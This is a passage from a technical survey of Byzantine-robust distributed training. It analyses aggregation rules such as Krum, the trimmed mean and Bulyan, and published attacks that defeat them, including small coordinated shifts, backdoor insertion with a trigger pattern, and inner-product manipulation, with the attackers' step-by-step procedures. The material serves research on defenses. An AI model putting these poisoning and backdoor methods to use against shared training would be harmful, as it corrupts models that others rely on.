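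This makes the results much weaker for large models. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, made the dependence on d explicit and compared the two rules with iterative filtering. This method from robust statistics repeatedly finds the direction in which the vectors vary most and removes those that lie too far out along it. The table below gives their bounds for the example above (n = 100, f = 10, s = 400), but with 10,000 parameters. Each parameter's gradient has noise of 1 per example, and the bounds again omit constants and logarithms.

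| Rule | Price of Byzantine workers | Sampling error | Bias from skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | √d·(f/n)/√s = 0.5 | d/√(ns) = 50 | √d/s = 0.25 |
| Trimmed mean | d·(f/n)/√s = 50 | d/√(ns) = 50 | none |
| Iterative filtering | √(f/n)/√s = 0.016 | √d/√(ns) = 0.5 | none |
| Lower bound for any method | (f/n)/√s = 0.005 | √d/√(ns) = 0.5 | none |

A single honest worker's gradient has a typical error of √d/√s = 5. A guarantee of 50 is therefore useless, since the server could do better by using the gradient of one honest worker chosen at random. The median's theorem also does not apply here. Among other conditions, it requires √(d·log(…)/(n − f)) to be below one half, where the logarithm depends on the amount of data and the size of the parameter space. Even if the logarithm is only 1, this means more than 4d honest workers, or over 40,000 in the example.

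Part of this weakness came from the method of proof. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared a rule's output with the average of the honest vectors in the same round and bounded the squared error by a multiple κ of their variance. For both rules, κ does not depend on d. Leaving out constants, κ is about 0.14 for the trimmed mean and 1.27 for the median with 100 workers and f = 10, and no rule can get below 0.125. The honest variance still grows in proportion to d, so the error bound does too. But a large model alone no longer makes the trimmed mean's guarantee worse than the error of one honest worker.

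### Experiments with wrong labels

Yin and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, with the training images divided randomly among the workers. In the first two experiments, the Byzantine workers replaced each label y with 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9. They then computed their gradients correctly, so the gradients they sent had moderate values. In a third experiment, each worker trained a model to completion by itself, and the server combined the models once. The Byzantine worker trained on random labels. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

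| Experiment | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 workers Byzantine | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network, 1 of 10 workers Byzantine | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |
| Logistic regression in one round, 1 of 10 workers Byzantine | 91.8% | 83.7% | 89.0% | not tested |

For logistic regression, a linear classifier, both rules recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. This experiment was far outside the range of the median's theorem. A linear classifier for MNIST has 7,850 parameters, so the theorem would require more than 31,000 workers, and the experiment used only 40.

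On the convolutional network, the median remained seven percentage points below the result without an attack. The experiments don't show how much of this gap the attacker caused, because Yin and colleagues did not report either rule's accuracy with only honest workers. A median uses the data less efficiently than an average, so some loss would be likely even without an attack. Yin and colleagues also set the trimming to exactly the number of Byzantine workers, which a server would not normally know. The attackers sent whatever gradients the wrong labels produced, without adapting them to the aggregation rule.

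### Small gradients are not enough

Neural network losses are not bowl-shaped, so theorems about training these networks generally guarantee only that it reaches a point where the gradient is small. This may be a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Ordinary training rarely stays at a saddle point for long, because slight disturbances push the model in a direction where the loss falls.

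Yin and colleagues' paper on saddle points showed that Byzantine workers can hold gradient descent near a saddle point. Suppose an aggregation rule guarantees an error of at most Δ. Near the saddle, the true gradient is shorter than Δ, so the attackers may be able to reverse it without exceeding the permitted error. If the loss falls with a slope of Δ/2 on one side of the saddle, they can make it appear to rise at the same slope, and every step then leads back to the saddle.

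In their remedy, the server moves the model to a random nearby point when the combined gradient becomes small, then continues training for a limited number of steps. If the model travels farther than a set distance, it has escaped from a saddle point, and normal training resumes. If it doesn't after several attempts, the server accepts the point as an approximate minimum. The true gradient there has norm at most 4Δ, and no method that receives only gradients with errors up to Δ can guarantee a norm below Δ/2.

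### An enormous error in one coordinate

Robust rules can also let training converge to a useless model when the errors are large. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, therefore argued that convergence is too weak a goal. Their attack exploits how distance adds up over many coordinates.

Suppose the honest gradients vary independently in each of d coordinates, with standard deviation σ. Each coordinate adds about 2σ² to the squared distance between two honest vectors, for a total of about 2dσ². A Byzantine worker that knows the honest vectors can send their average, whose squared distance to each of them is only about dσ². If it adds γ to one coordinate, that distance rises to about dσ² + γ², which is still less than the distance between honest vectors as long as γ is less than √d·σ. In a model with a million parameters,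 the worker can therefore shift one parameter's gradient by almost 1,000σ, and Krum will still select its vector over every honest one.

Colluding attackers can move further from the honest mean by all sending the same vector, at distance γ from that mean. For n = 51 and f = 12, Krum uses 37 neighbors per score. A Byzantine vector has 11 identical copies among its neighbors, so only the other 26 are honest and its score is 26(dσ² + γ²). An honest vector's score is about 37 × 2dσ². The Byzantine score stays lower until γ reaches about 1.36√d·σ, or 1,360σ for a million parameters.

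The true geometric median is vulnerable for a similar reason, although it does not select a single vector. Suppose the same 12 workers all send a vector far away along one coordinate. Each honest vector lies about √d·σ from the center, almost entirely in the other coordinates, so it pulls only weakly against a shift along this one. The pulls balance when the geometric median has moved by about 0.32√d·σ, which is 320σ for a million parameters. El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that changing the definition of distance does not solve the problem. With distances based on pth powers instead of squares, how far an attacker can shift one coordinate still grows at least like the pth root of d.

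A single parameter among a million can matter a great deal. For example, the last layer of a classifier usually has one parameter per class that it adds to that class's score. If one of these parameters becomes large enough, the model assigns every input to that class. A neural network's loss may also be nearly flat when a parameter is that large, so honest gradients may not bring the model back.

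In experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, El Mhamdi and colleagues found that the attack ranged from strong to completely effective against the existing distance-based rules, Krum and one they called GeoMed. Krum looks for the most compact group of n − f vectors. GeoMed outputs the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others, so despite its name it is not the geometric median defined above.

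A coordinate-wise median stops this attack. With n = 51 and f = 12, the attackers can shift it by only about 0.4σ in any one coordinate. But they can do this in all d coordinates at once, and for a million parameters the shifts add up to a vector of length 400σ. That is slightly longer than the displacement of the geometric median, although it is made up of a million small errors instead of a single large one.

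### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues combined the two approaches in a rule called Bulyan. It first selects vectors by distance and then aggregates them coordinate by coordinate:

1. The server runs Krum on all the vectors it has received, moves the winner to a list of selected vectors, and removes it from the pool.
2. It repeats this on the remaining vectors until it has selected n − 2f − 2 of them.
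3. In each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values.
4. It averages the n − 4f − 2 selected values closest to that median, and this average is its output for the coordinate.

Other rules can replace Krum in the first step. *FedGraM* (2025) explains that if such a rule outputs a vector the server did not receive, the server selects the received vector nearest to that output.

Step 1 may well select the Byzantine vector with the huge coordinate. Suppose n = 7 and f = 1, so the server selects three vectors, with values of 1.9, 2.1 and 1,000 in the attacked coordinate. The median is 2.1. Since n − 4f − 2 = 1, the server averages only the value closest to the median, which is the median itself, and outputs 2.1.

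Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, a much stricter condition than Krum's. Krum's theorem requires at least 2f + 3 vectors, and that many must remain in the pool for the last selection, so the server can select at most n − 2f − 2. Up to f of the selected vectors may be Byzantine, so the server must select at least 2f + 1 to guarantee an honest majority in every coordinate. Both limits can hold only if n − 2f − 2 ≥ 2f + 1, which gives n ≥ 4f + 3. With 100 workers, Bulyan tolerates 24 Byzantine ones and Krum 48.

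These counts come from *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021). The 2018 paper selects n − 2f vectors and averages n − 4f values, and Baruch and colleagues repeat those numbers. Under those counts, Krum would choose the last vector from only 2f + 1, two fewer than its theorem requires.

In step 4, a Byzantine value can enter the average only if it is at least as close to the median as some honest value that the server leaves out. This limits the attackers' influence on each coordinate to roughly the variation among honest workers in that coordinate. El Mhamdi and colleagues expressed the limit as O(1/√d) of the spread of whole vectors. They also proved that Bulyan keeps the (α, f)-resilience of the aggregation rule inside it. In their experiments, training with Bulyan under attack converged as if the server had used only honest gradients, although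 the workers needed larger minibatches.

Bulyan has the same demanding noise condition as Krum, and *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives both rules the same factor η. With n = 51 workers and f = 12, the largest f Bulyan allows for that n, the server selects 25 vectors and keeps only their median in each coordinate, so most of the honest workers' data has little effect on the result. The server can compute the pairwise distances once and reuse them for each selection, so Bulyan needs no more of them than Krum does.

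### What attackers were expected to do

By the end of 2018, published defenses could handle random vectors, reversed gradients, wrong labels and a huge error in one coordinate. In February 2019, Baruch and colleagues called Bulyan the state of the art. They wrote that all attacks and defenses up to then rested on the assumption that an attacker must make large changes to one or more parameters to do serious harm. The assumption was plausible because SGD tolerates small disturbances, and a little random noise can even help it converge. If a rule removed everything conspicuous, the rest seemed to be the kind of noise that training already tolerated.

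The theorems limited the combined vector's error to some multiple of the spread of the honest gradients, but left open what an attacker could achieve within that limit. Yin and colleagues had already warned that moderate values, which are hard to detect, can seriously harm plain averaging. Their experiments with wrong labels confirmed this, but their robust rules coped with those values. Random errors point in a new direction each round and largely cancel over time, whereas an attacker can push in the same direction every round. Baruch and colleagues used small shifts of this kind to defeat Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan.

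## 2019: Small shifts hidden in honest disagreement

Baruch and colleagues published an attack in 2019 in which every Byzantine worker sends the same vector. This vector differs slightly from the honest average in each coordinate, by no more than honest workers' vectors often do. The attack did more damage under Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan than with no defense.

### Forging the vector

In each round, the attackers do the following:

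1. They compute honest updates from the data on the machines they control.
2. For each coordinate j, they calculate the average μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of these updates.
3. They all send the vector whose coordinates are μⱼ + zσⱼ, with the same number z for every coordinate.

The attackers can also subtract zσⱼ, since the honest values are assumed to follow a symmetric bell curve. The four honest workers from the first section send 1.8, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1, which have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.12. With z = 1.5, the attackers could send 1.82, which is closer to the average than the honest value of 1.8.

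The attackers in Krum's theorem know every honest vector, but those described by Baruch and colleagues need only their own data. All workers draw from the same distribution, so the corrupted machines' data is a fair sample. Attackers with 12 corrupted machines would typically misjudge the honest average by 0.29 standard deviations and the standard deviation itself by about a fifth. A reviewer for NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) noted that the paper did not say whether the attackers in its experiments were limited to their own data. Later tests often drop this restriction. For example, *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which studies a robust version of the Muon training method, computes the forged vectors directly from the honest workers' messages.

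Over 10,000 rounds, random errors of size σ add up to only about 100σ, while a constant shift of 0.5σ adds up to 5,000σ. In practice the model stops moving before the shift adds up to that much. If the combined vector is always the true gradient plus 0.5σ in each coordinate, training stops where the true gradient is −0.5σ in each coordinate rather than zero. The loss could still be reduced there, but the model stays put because the combined gradient is zero.

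### How large the shift can be

Baruch and colleagues chose z with the trimmed mean in mind, in the variant that averages the n − 2f values nearest the median. If the attackers' common value is itself the median, the copies are at distance zero and enter the average first. If there are at least n − 2f copies, nothing else enters it. To make their value the median, the attackers need enough honest workers on the far side of it to form a majority with them. That number is

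s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

In the preprint's example, 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest workers whose values are farther from the mean than their own. The preprint takes the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where n is the number of workers, s is the number of honest workers the attackers need, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Here (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75.

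This overstates z, because the fraction treats all 50 workers as if they followed the bell curve, although 24 of them are attackers. On average, only one of the 26 honest workers lies beyond 1.75σ. The chance that at least two do is 28%, so the attackers would usually fail to control the median. The published version counts only the honest workers and uses (n − f − s)/(n − f). One of the reviews of the paper by Baruch and colleagues gives the same fraction. In the example it is 24/26, or 0.923, which lowers z to 1.43 and raises the attackers' chance of success to 60%.

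| Workers n | Byzantine f | Honest workers needed, s | z, preprint | z, published formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 51 | 12 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

Most of the experiments use the setting in the second row, but Baruch and colleagues ran them with z = 1 and z = 1.5. They justified 1.5 as slightly less than the 1.75 of their example, "to leave room for inaccuracies" in the estimates. But that example has twice as many attackers. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, the attackers need 14 honest workers whose values lie beyond their own, and at z = 1.5 they can expect between two and three.

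The experiments therefore do not test the formula. Their attacks succeeded with shifts two to four times as large as the published formula allows. This is possible because attackers can influence a trimmed mean without controlling the median, as long as their values are among the n − 2f closest to it. With 12 of 51 workers corrupted, the rule averages 27 values, and at the formula's z these normally include all 12 copies of the attackers' value. A larger z can do more harm even if the rule discards a few of the copies.

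### Why Krum suffers most

The distances follow much the same pattern as in the 2018 attack on a single coordinate. If the noise is independent across coordinates, the squared distance is about 2dσ² between two honest vectors, (1 + z²)dσ² between a forged vector and an honest one, and zero between two forged vectors.

For z below 1, a forged vector is closer to every honest vector than the honest vectors are to one another. It also estimates the true gradient better than any single honest vector does, with a squared error of z²dσ² compared with dσ². Krum is designed to select such a vector, which is dangerous because its error points the same way in every round.

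With n = 51 and f = 12, 11 of a forged vector's 37 neighbors are copies of it, so only the other 26 add to its score.

| z | Score of a forged vector, in units of dσ² | Score of an honest vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.5 | 65 |
| 1 | 52 | 74 |
| 1.5 | 84.5 | 74 |

The scores are equal when 26(1 + z²) = 74, which gives z = 1.36. For smaller z, Krum outputs the forged vector. The threshold matches the one for the earlier attack on a single coordinate because Krum's scores depend only on the total length of the deviation, whether the attacker puts it in one coordinate or spreads it over a million.

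A server could check for identical vectors, but the attackers can easily disguise theirs. If each adds its own random noise of 0.1σ to every coordinate, the threshold falls only from 1.36 to 1.35.

The attack works with very few corrupted workers. With f = 3 the threshold is still 1.04, and a single forged vector among honest ones has the lowest score whenever z is below 1. This fits an experiment by Baruch and colleagues, in which corrupting 5% of the workers with z = 1 cut accuracy under Krum by a third.

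The calculation does not explain all of their results. It predicts that Krum rejects the forged vectors at z = 1.5, but they report that Krum selected them at that value in the MNIST experiment. The threshold depends on how the scores are computed. For example, it would be about 1.75 if a program added up plain distances instead of squared ones.

### Accuracy under each rule

Baruch and colleagues trained two networks with 51 workers. The MNIST network had one hidden layer and almost 80,000 parameters, and it reached 96.1% accuracy without an attack. The CIFAR-10 network was convolutional, with about a million parameters, and reached only 59.6%.

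They first measured the effect of the shift by itself. Every worker added zσ to every coordinate, and the server took a plain average.

| z | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy | 96.1% | 89.0% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 59.6% | 28.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

CIFAR-10 is much more sensitive than MNIST. Baruch and colleagues argue that workers soon agree on the right direction for an easy task like MNIST but disagree more on a harder one, which increases σ and lets attackers hide larger shifts.

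They then corrupted only some of the workers. On CIFAR-10, 20% of the workers, or about ten, used z = 1. The table compares the resulting loss of accuracy with the shift that each rule should pass on to the model if honest values follow a bell curve. The losses are relative to 59.6%. (A fall of 66 percentage points would be impossible.)

| Rule | Calculated shift per coordinate | Loss of accuracy | Remaining accuracy |
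|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2σ | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0σ | 66% | 20% |

With ten forged vectors among 51, the average shifts by 10/51 of σ. The trimmed mean discards 20 values in each coordinate, nearly all of them honest, because the forged values are closer to the median than many honest ones. Forged values then make up ten of the remaining 31. Bulyan increases the forged share in two stages. It first applies Krum repeatedly to select 31 vectors, including nearly all the forged ones, then averages only the 11 values nearest their median in each coordinate. About half of those 11 are forged.

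Krum outputs the forged vector itself. With ten attackers, accuracy under Krum fell to 20%, almost the same as the 20.9% in the previous experiment, in which all 51 workers added 1σ.

The order was the same on MNIST, with 12 attackers and z = 1.5. Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and the trimmed mean, and plain averaging did best. Baruch and colleagues write in the published abstract that the attack makes the defenses consistently select Byzantine workers and discard honest ones.

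One reviewer called these experiments "oversimplified" because they used small datasets and only one arrangement of workers. The network also got 40% of its test images wrong without an attack, which makes it a weak basis for measuring damage. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues repeated the attack in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) on a better network, ResNet-20, which reached 91.7% on CIFAR-10 when only honest workers contributed. They used ten workers, four of them Byzantine, and z = 0.3, which is less than either version of the formula allows. They also tested attackers who trained honestly on wrong labels. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

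| Rule | Small shifts, z = 0.3 | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 21.4% | 31.9% |
| Geometric median | 22.0% | 83.1% |
| Krum | 21.5% | 83.2% |
| Krum, only three attackers | 22.4% | 83.5% |
| Zeno | 33.4% | 91.7% |

The Zeno rule tests each gradient on a few examples held by the server. The coordinate-wise median did badly in both columns, so this attack is probably not the only reason for its low score. The scores of the geometric median and Krum differ clearly between the columns. Krum's theorem covers three attackers among ten workers but not four, yet reducing the number from four to three made almost no difference.

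Allen-Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to the rules' disregard of earlier rounds. They describe the attack as statistically indistinguishable from honest behavior in any single round, but over T rounds the attackers' summed gradients drift away from the honest ones in proportion to T, while honest workers' sums drift apart only in proportion to √T. Their method adds up each worker's gradients over time and permanently expels workers whose sums stray too far. It kept accuracy at about 92%. Because the server must keep a record of each worker, the method also assumes that Byzantine workers cannot change identities. Krum and the medians require only a limit on the number of Byzantine workers in each round.

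### Backdoors

A server can easily notice an attack that ruins a model's accuracy, and may respond by excluding groups of workers and checking whether accuracy recovers. Baruch and colleagues considered this kind of attack "not very interesting" because the attacker gains nothing from it later. A reviewer objected that a company might well gain from ruining a competitor's training.

They were more interested in backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behavior that a chosen input sets off, while the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs stays normal. A face recognition system might, for example, mistake one particular person for another. To create one, the attackers use the permitted range around the honest average differently. Instead of moving every coordinate by the same number of standard deviations, they look for the point within the range that best produces the behavior they want:

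1. They estimate μⱼ and σⱼ as before. In these experiments, workers send the parameters of their locally trained models instead of gradients, so the μⱼ together describe a working model.
2. Starting from this model, they train on the backdoor inputs with the labels they want. The loss is α times the error on these inputs plus (1 − α) times a penalty for moving away from the starting point.
3. The penalty adds up the squares of (new parameter − old parameter)/(zσⱼ). It is small while each parameter stays within its range and rises quickly outside it.
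4. They move any parameter that is still outside the range μⱼ ± zσⱼ back to its edge, and all of them send the result.

A smaller α makes the forged model harder to detect, so the attackers use the smallest value that still produces the backdoor. With 12 of 51 workers corrupted, α = 0.2 and z = 0.2 were enough. This z is below even the published formula's limit of 0.36.

In the first experiment, the backdoor attack aimed to make the model assign a single training image to the next class. The model did so more than 95% of the time throughout training. Accuracy on ordinary MNIST images fell by less than one percentage point under every rule. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 59.6% to 57.9% under the trimmed mean and to about 54% under Krum and Bulyan.

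In the second experiment, the backdoor pattern was a bright square of 5 × 5 pixels in the upper left corner of the image. In each round, the attackers trained on 1,000 random images with this square, all labelled as class 0. The table shows the model's accuracy on ordinary images and the share of images with the square that it assigned to class 0.

| Rule | MNIST, ordinary | CIFAR-10, ordinary | MNIST, with square | CIFAR-10, with square |
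|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1% | 59.6% | – | – |
| Average | 96.0% | 59.1% | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3% | 55.6% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 95.2% | 52.5% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 95.3% | 51.9% | 99.9% | 84.3% |

On MNIST, the backdoor worked almost perfectly despite the robust rules, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10, by up to eight points, but someone training a model for a new task would not know what accuracy to expect. In the published abstract, Baruch and colleagues concede that backdoors also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes.

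The average again did much better. On CIFAR-10, only 7.3% of the images with the square were classified as class 0, less than the 10% expected from random guessing.

### Why servers cannot return to averaging

Averaging did best in both kinds of experiment because it includes every honest worker. With 12 attackers among 51 workers and z = 1.5, the average shifts by 1.5σ × 12/51, or about 0.35σ. But the attackers in these experiments designed their vectors for rules that discard outliers. If the attackers know that the server averages, a single one can use the formula from the first section to control the model completely.

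The attackers can also proceed without knowing which rule the server has chosen. Baruch and colleagues suggest a hybrid attack in which one corrupted worker sends a huge vector and the others send the small shift. If the server averages, the huge vector ruins the model. If it uses a robust rule, the rule discards that vector and the attackers lose only one of their 12 workers.

Averaging is also vulnerable to the backdoor attack. In another MNIST experiment, the attackers raised z to 1 and α to 0.5. With averaging, the backdoor then worked on 100% of the images with the square, and accuracy on ordinary images was still 95.6%. Under these settings, accuracy on ordinary images fell further with the robust rules, so a server using one of them might have noticed a problem.

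### Does the attack only violate the theorems' assumptions?

Playing devil's advocate, another reviewer of the paper by Baruch and colleagues summarized its message as "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work" and asked whether this was a tautology. The hypothesis is that honest updates vary little enough for robust statistics to work, and the reviewer wanted a thorough analysis of how that hypothesis fails. In the meta-review, NeurIPS (2019) accepted the attack as strong and useful but noted that some of the defeated methods may still be robust in their original setting.

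For Krum, the objection is logically correct. With n = 51 and f = 12, Krum's theorem requires the true gradient to be more than 23.5 times as long as one worker's typical noise, √d·σ. A forged vector with z = 1.5 differs from the true gradient by 1.5√d·σ, or less than 6.4% of the gradient's length under this condition. Even if Krum selected it in every round, the model would make at least 93% of the intended progress. The attack becomes dangerous only when the noise is comparable to the gradient, and the theorem doesn't apply in that case.

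But training spends much of its time there. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, measured the ratio of noise to gradient length over the first 100 steps of training, when gradients are usually long. For 18 workers and f = 5, Multi-Krum's condition requires a ratio below 0.08. The ratio was too high at every batch size they tried, up to 256 examples, and they concluded that the widely used rule "does not seem to provide any practical guarantee". They describe Baruch and colleagues' attack as a consequence of this. A rule that averages the most compact group of n − f vectors has a milder condition, which held at ordinary batch sizes for f = 1 but failed even at 256 for f = 5.

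These measurements come from one small model and dataset, but the problem gets worse whenever training succeeds. *Fall of Empires* (2019) points out that Krum's condition becomes less likely to hold as training converges, because the gradient shrinks but the noise does not.

Another problem with the tautology objection is that Krum's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Krum had worked in the 2017 experiments with minibatches as small as three examples, so before 2019 one could reasonably hope it was safe well beyond the region covered by the proof. The attack showed that Krum can fail badly there, but not where failure begins. A reviewer complained that the paper gave no simple rule for predicting when a defense would break.

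Baruch and colleagues' claim to have beaten "all existing defenses" was too broad, because they had not tested DRACO, a 2018 method that the same reviewer pointed to. DRACO gives several workers the same computation, so it does not depend on how much honest gradients vary.

The objection is weaker for the median and the trimmed mean, because their theorems do not require the gradient to be longer than the noise. The theorems allow an error proportional to the honest noise in every coordinate, which is the kind of error this attack causes. For a model with a million parameters, they allow far more error than the attack causes.

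Tighter bounds on the error in each round would not rule out the attack either. Allouah and colleagues later proposed a guarantee that limits the squared error of the combined vector to κ times the variance of the honest updates, and no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). With ten attackers among 51 workers, the lowest possible κ is 10/31, or 0.32. The trimmed mean's calculated shift of 0.5σ in the CIFAR-10 experiment has a squared error of only 0.25 times the variance, yet accuracy fell by 45%. Even a rule with the best possible guarantee could therefore allow a shift of this size in every round. The server can shrink the shift by reducing the variance, for instance by having workers send momentum, a running average of their past gradients. Researchers still use the attack to test such methods. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*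 (2026) includes it among four attacks carried out by eight of 20 workers.

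## 2019: An answer close to the truth that points the wrong way

A second attack from 2019 makes the server's combined vector point away from the true gradient, so that each step raises the loss. Cong Xie, Sanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta described it in *Fall of Empires* and called it inner product manipulation. It exploits guarantees that limit only the distance between the combined vector and the true gradient. Once the gradient is shorter than that limit, the combined vector can stay within it and still point the wrong way.

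### Distance and direction

Suppose the true gradient g is the vector from the origin to (3, 0), and an aggregation rule guarantees an error of at most 2. Its output then lies in a disk of radius 2 around (3, 0). Every vector from the origin to a point in this disk is within 42 degrees of g, so a small enough step in the direction opposite the output always lowers the loss.

As training proceeds, the gradient shrinks but the noise does not, so the disk stays the same size. When g reaches (1, 0), the disk contains the origin and extends to (−1, 0). The output can now be (−0.5, 0), which has an error of only 1.5, but a step against it raises the loss. The output (1, 2) has a larger error of 2, but a step against it still lowers the loss because it is 63 degrees from g.

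The sign of the inner product ⟨g, F⟩ decides whether a small step against the output F lowers the loss. If the error is at most r, then

⟨g, F⟩ ≥ ‖g‖ × (‖g‖ − r),

which ensures progress only while the gradient is longer than r. Yin and colleagues had used the same fact in 2018 to show how attackers can hold training near a saddle point.

On a bowl-shaped loss, limiting the distance from the true gradient still limits the damage. If the loss is x²/2, the gradient is x, and with r = 0.5 the attackers can push the model uphill from its minimum at 0. Once the model is more than 0.5 from the minimum, the gradient is longer than r, so the steps lead back down. The damage isn't guaranteed to stay limited in neural networks, because their losses can also have small gradients where the model is useless.

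### Reversing the median

*Fall of Empires* gives an example with one parameter. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, so the server raises the parameter when it should lower it. This median came from an honest worker and is only 0.2 from the honest average. Two Byzantine values of −0.2 would have had the same effect without looking suspicious.

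This works because the attackers are as numerous as the median allows. With n = 2f + 1, there are k = f + 1 honest workers. If all f Byzantine values lie below the honest ones, the median is the smallest honest value. The smallest of k numbers is always at least s/√(k − 1) below their mean, where s is the standard deviation of those same k numbers, calculated by dividing by k. Goroncy and Rychlik (2006), in *How Deviant Can You Be?*, credit this inequality to Boyd and Hawkins, who derived it independently in 1971. It has a short proof:

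1. Let the smallest number be a below the mean and the largest M above it. Each number's deviation dᵢ from the mean then lies between −a and M, so (dᵢ + a)(M − dᵢ) is never negative.
2. Add this product over all k numbers. The deviations sum to zero, which leaves s² ≤ aM.
3. The other k − 1 deviations must cancel M, and none of them is below −a, so M ≤ (k − 1)a.
4. Together these give s² ≤ (k − 1)a², and therefore a ≥ s/√(k − 1).

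In the example, s is 0.163 and k is 3, so the smallest honest value must be at least 0.115 below the average of 0.1, which makes it negative. The attackers can reverse the median's sign whenever the honest average is closer to zero than s/√(k − 1). If the average is negative, they send values above the honest ones instead. In a model with many parameters, they make this choice separately for each coordinate.

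### An error in the theorem

The median theorem in *Fall of Empires* concerns the average output over the random choice of minibatches. It replaces s with σ, the standard deviation of the honest values' distribution. The smallest honest value would then be, on average, at least σ/√(k − 1) below the true gradient. For this step, the proof cites Hawkins, as well as *Bounds on Expectations of Linear Systematic Statistics Based on Dependent Samples* by Arnold and Groeneveld (1979).

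The claim is false in general. It does not follow from the inequality for a fixed set of numbers, because averaging that inequality over many rounds gives a formula with the average of s in place of σ, and for independent values the average of s is smaller than σ. Suppose there are two honest workers and one attacker, and each honest worker sends g + 1 or g − 1 with equal probability. Then σ = 1 and k = 2, so the claim implies that the smaller honest value averages g − 1 or less. But the smaller value is g + 1 in the quarter of rounds when both workers send g + 1, and g − 1 in the rest, so its true average is g − 0.5. If g = 0.7, the theorem's condition holds, since 0.7 is less than 1, but the attacker can push the median's average no lower than 0.2, which still has the right sign.

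Replacing σ with a smaller fixed multiple of σ would not make the theorem correct. Suppose an honest value is 100 above g about once in 10,000 rounds and 0.01 below g otherwise. Its standard deviation is 1, but the smallest of any number of such values is never more than 0.01 below g. For the smallest of several values with the same mean, the general upper bound in *Expectation bounds on linear estimators from dependent samples* is likewise just that mean. Replacing σ with the average of s does make the theorem correct.

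For ordinary noise, the mistake matters little, because the attack is stronger than the theorem claims. If 13 honest values follow a bell curve, the smallest is on average 1.67σ below the mean, almost six times the claimed 0.29σ. The number of attackers matters much more. Twelve attackers among 25 workers can reverse any coordinate whose true gradient is smaller than 1.67σ. Five can push the median only to the eighth smallest of 20 honest values, which lowers the limit to about 0.31σ.

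### Why Krum selects a small reversed vector

Krum would reject an outlier like −4, so the attackers all send −εv̄, where v̄ is the honest average and ε is a small positive number. This vector points the wrong way, but it is short, so its distance from the honest average is only (1 + ε)‖v̄‖.

Identical copies of the forged vector also lower its Krum score, as in the attack by Baruch and colleagues, because the distance between them is zero. With n = 2f + 3, the smallest n that Krum's theorem allows, only two of a forged vector's f + 1 nearest neighbors are honest and add to its score, whereas all f + 1 neighbors of an honest vector add to its own.

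In the Krum example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.217, and three attackers each send −0.1. Krum scores each value by summing its squared distances to its four nearest neighbors, then outputs the value with the lowest score. The nearest neighbors of a forged value are the other two forged values, 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the worker that sent 0, so Krum outputs −0.1. The plain average of all nine values is 0.11, which has the right sign.

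*Fall of Empires* proves that Krum outputs −εv̄ if n = 2f + 3 and the k = f + 3 honest gradients meet these conditions:

- Each honest gradient is within ‖v̄‖ of the honest average.
- Any two honest gradients are at least ε‖v̄‖ apart.
- There are enough honest workers: k > 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

An honest gradient is then at most (2 + ε)‖v̄‖ from a forged vector, so the forged score is at most 2(2 + ε)²‖v̄‖². Every neighbor of an honest vector is at least ε‖v̄‖ away, so an honest score is at least (k − 2)ε²‖v̄‖². The requirement on k makes the forged score smaller.

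For ε = 0.5, this means more than 52 honest workers. With the 14 in the experiments, the formula would require ε above 1.38. A different estimate applies to noisy gradients in a model with many parameters. If the noise is independent across coordinates, 11 attackers among 25 workers win when (1 + ε)‖v̄‖ is less than about 3.3 times the typical error of one honest gradient. The table compares both calculations with the experimental results for Krum.

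| ε | Honest workers the theorem requires | Longest honest average at which the forged vector wins, relative to one worker's noise | Training with Krum, 14 honest workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 884 | 3.0 | failed |
| 0.5 | more than 52 | 2.2 | failed |
| 1 | more than 20 | 1.7 | failed |
| 10 | theorem cannot apply | 0.3 | succeeded |

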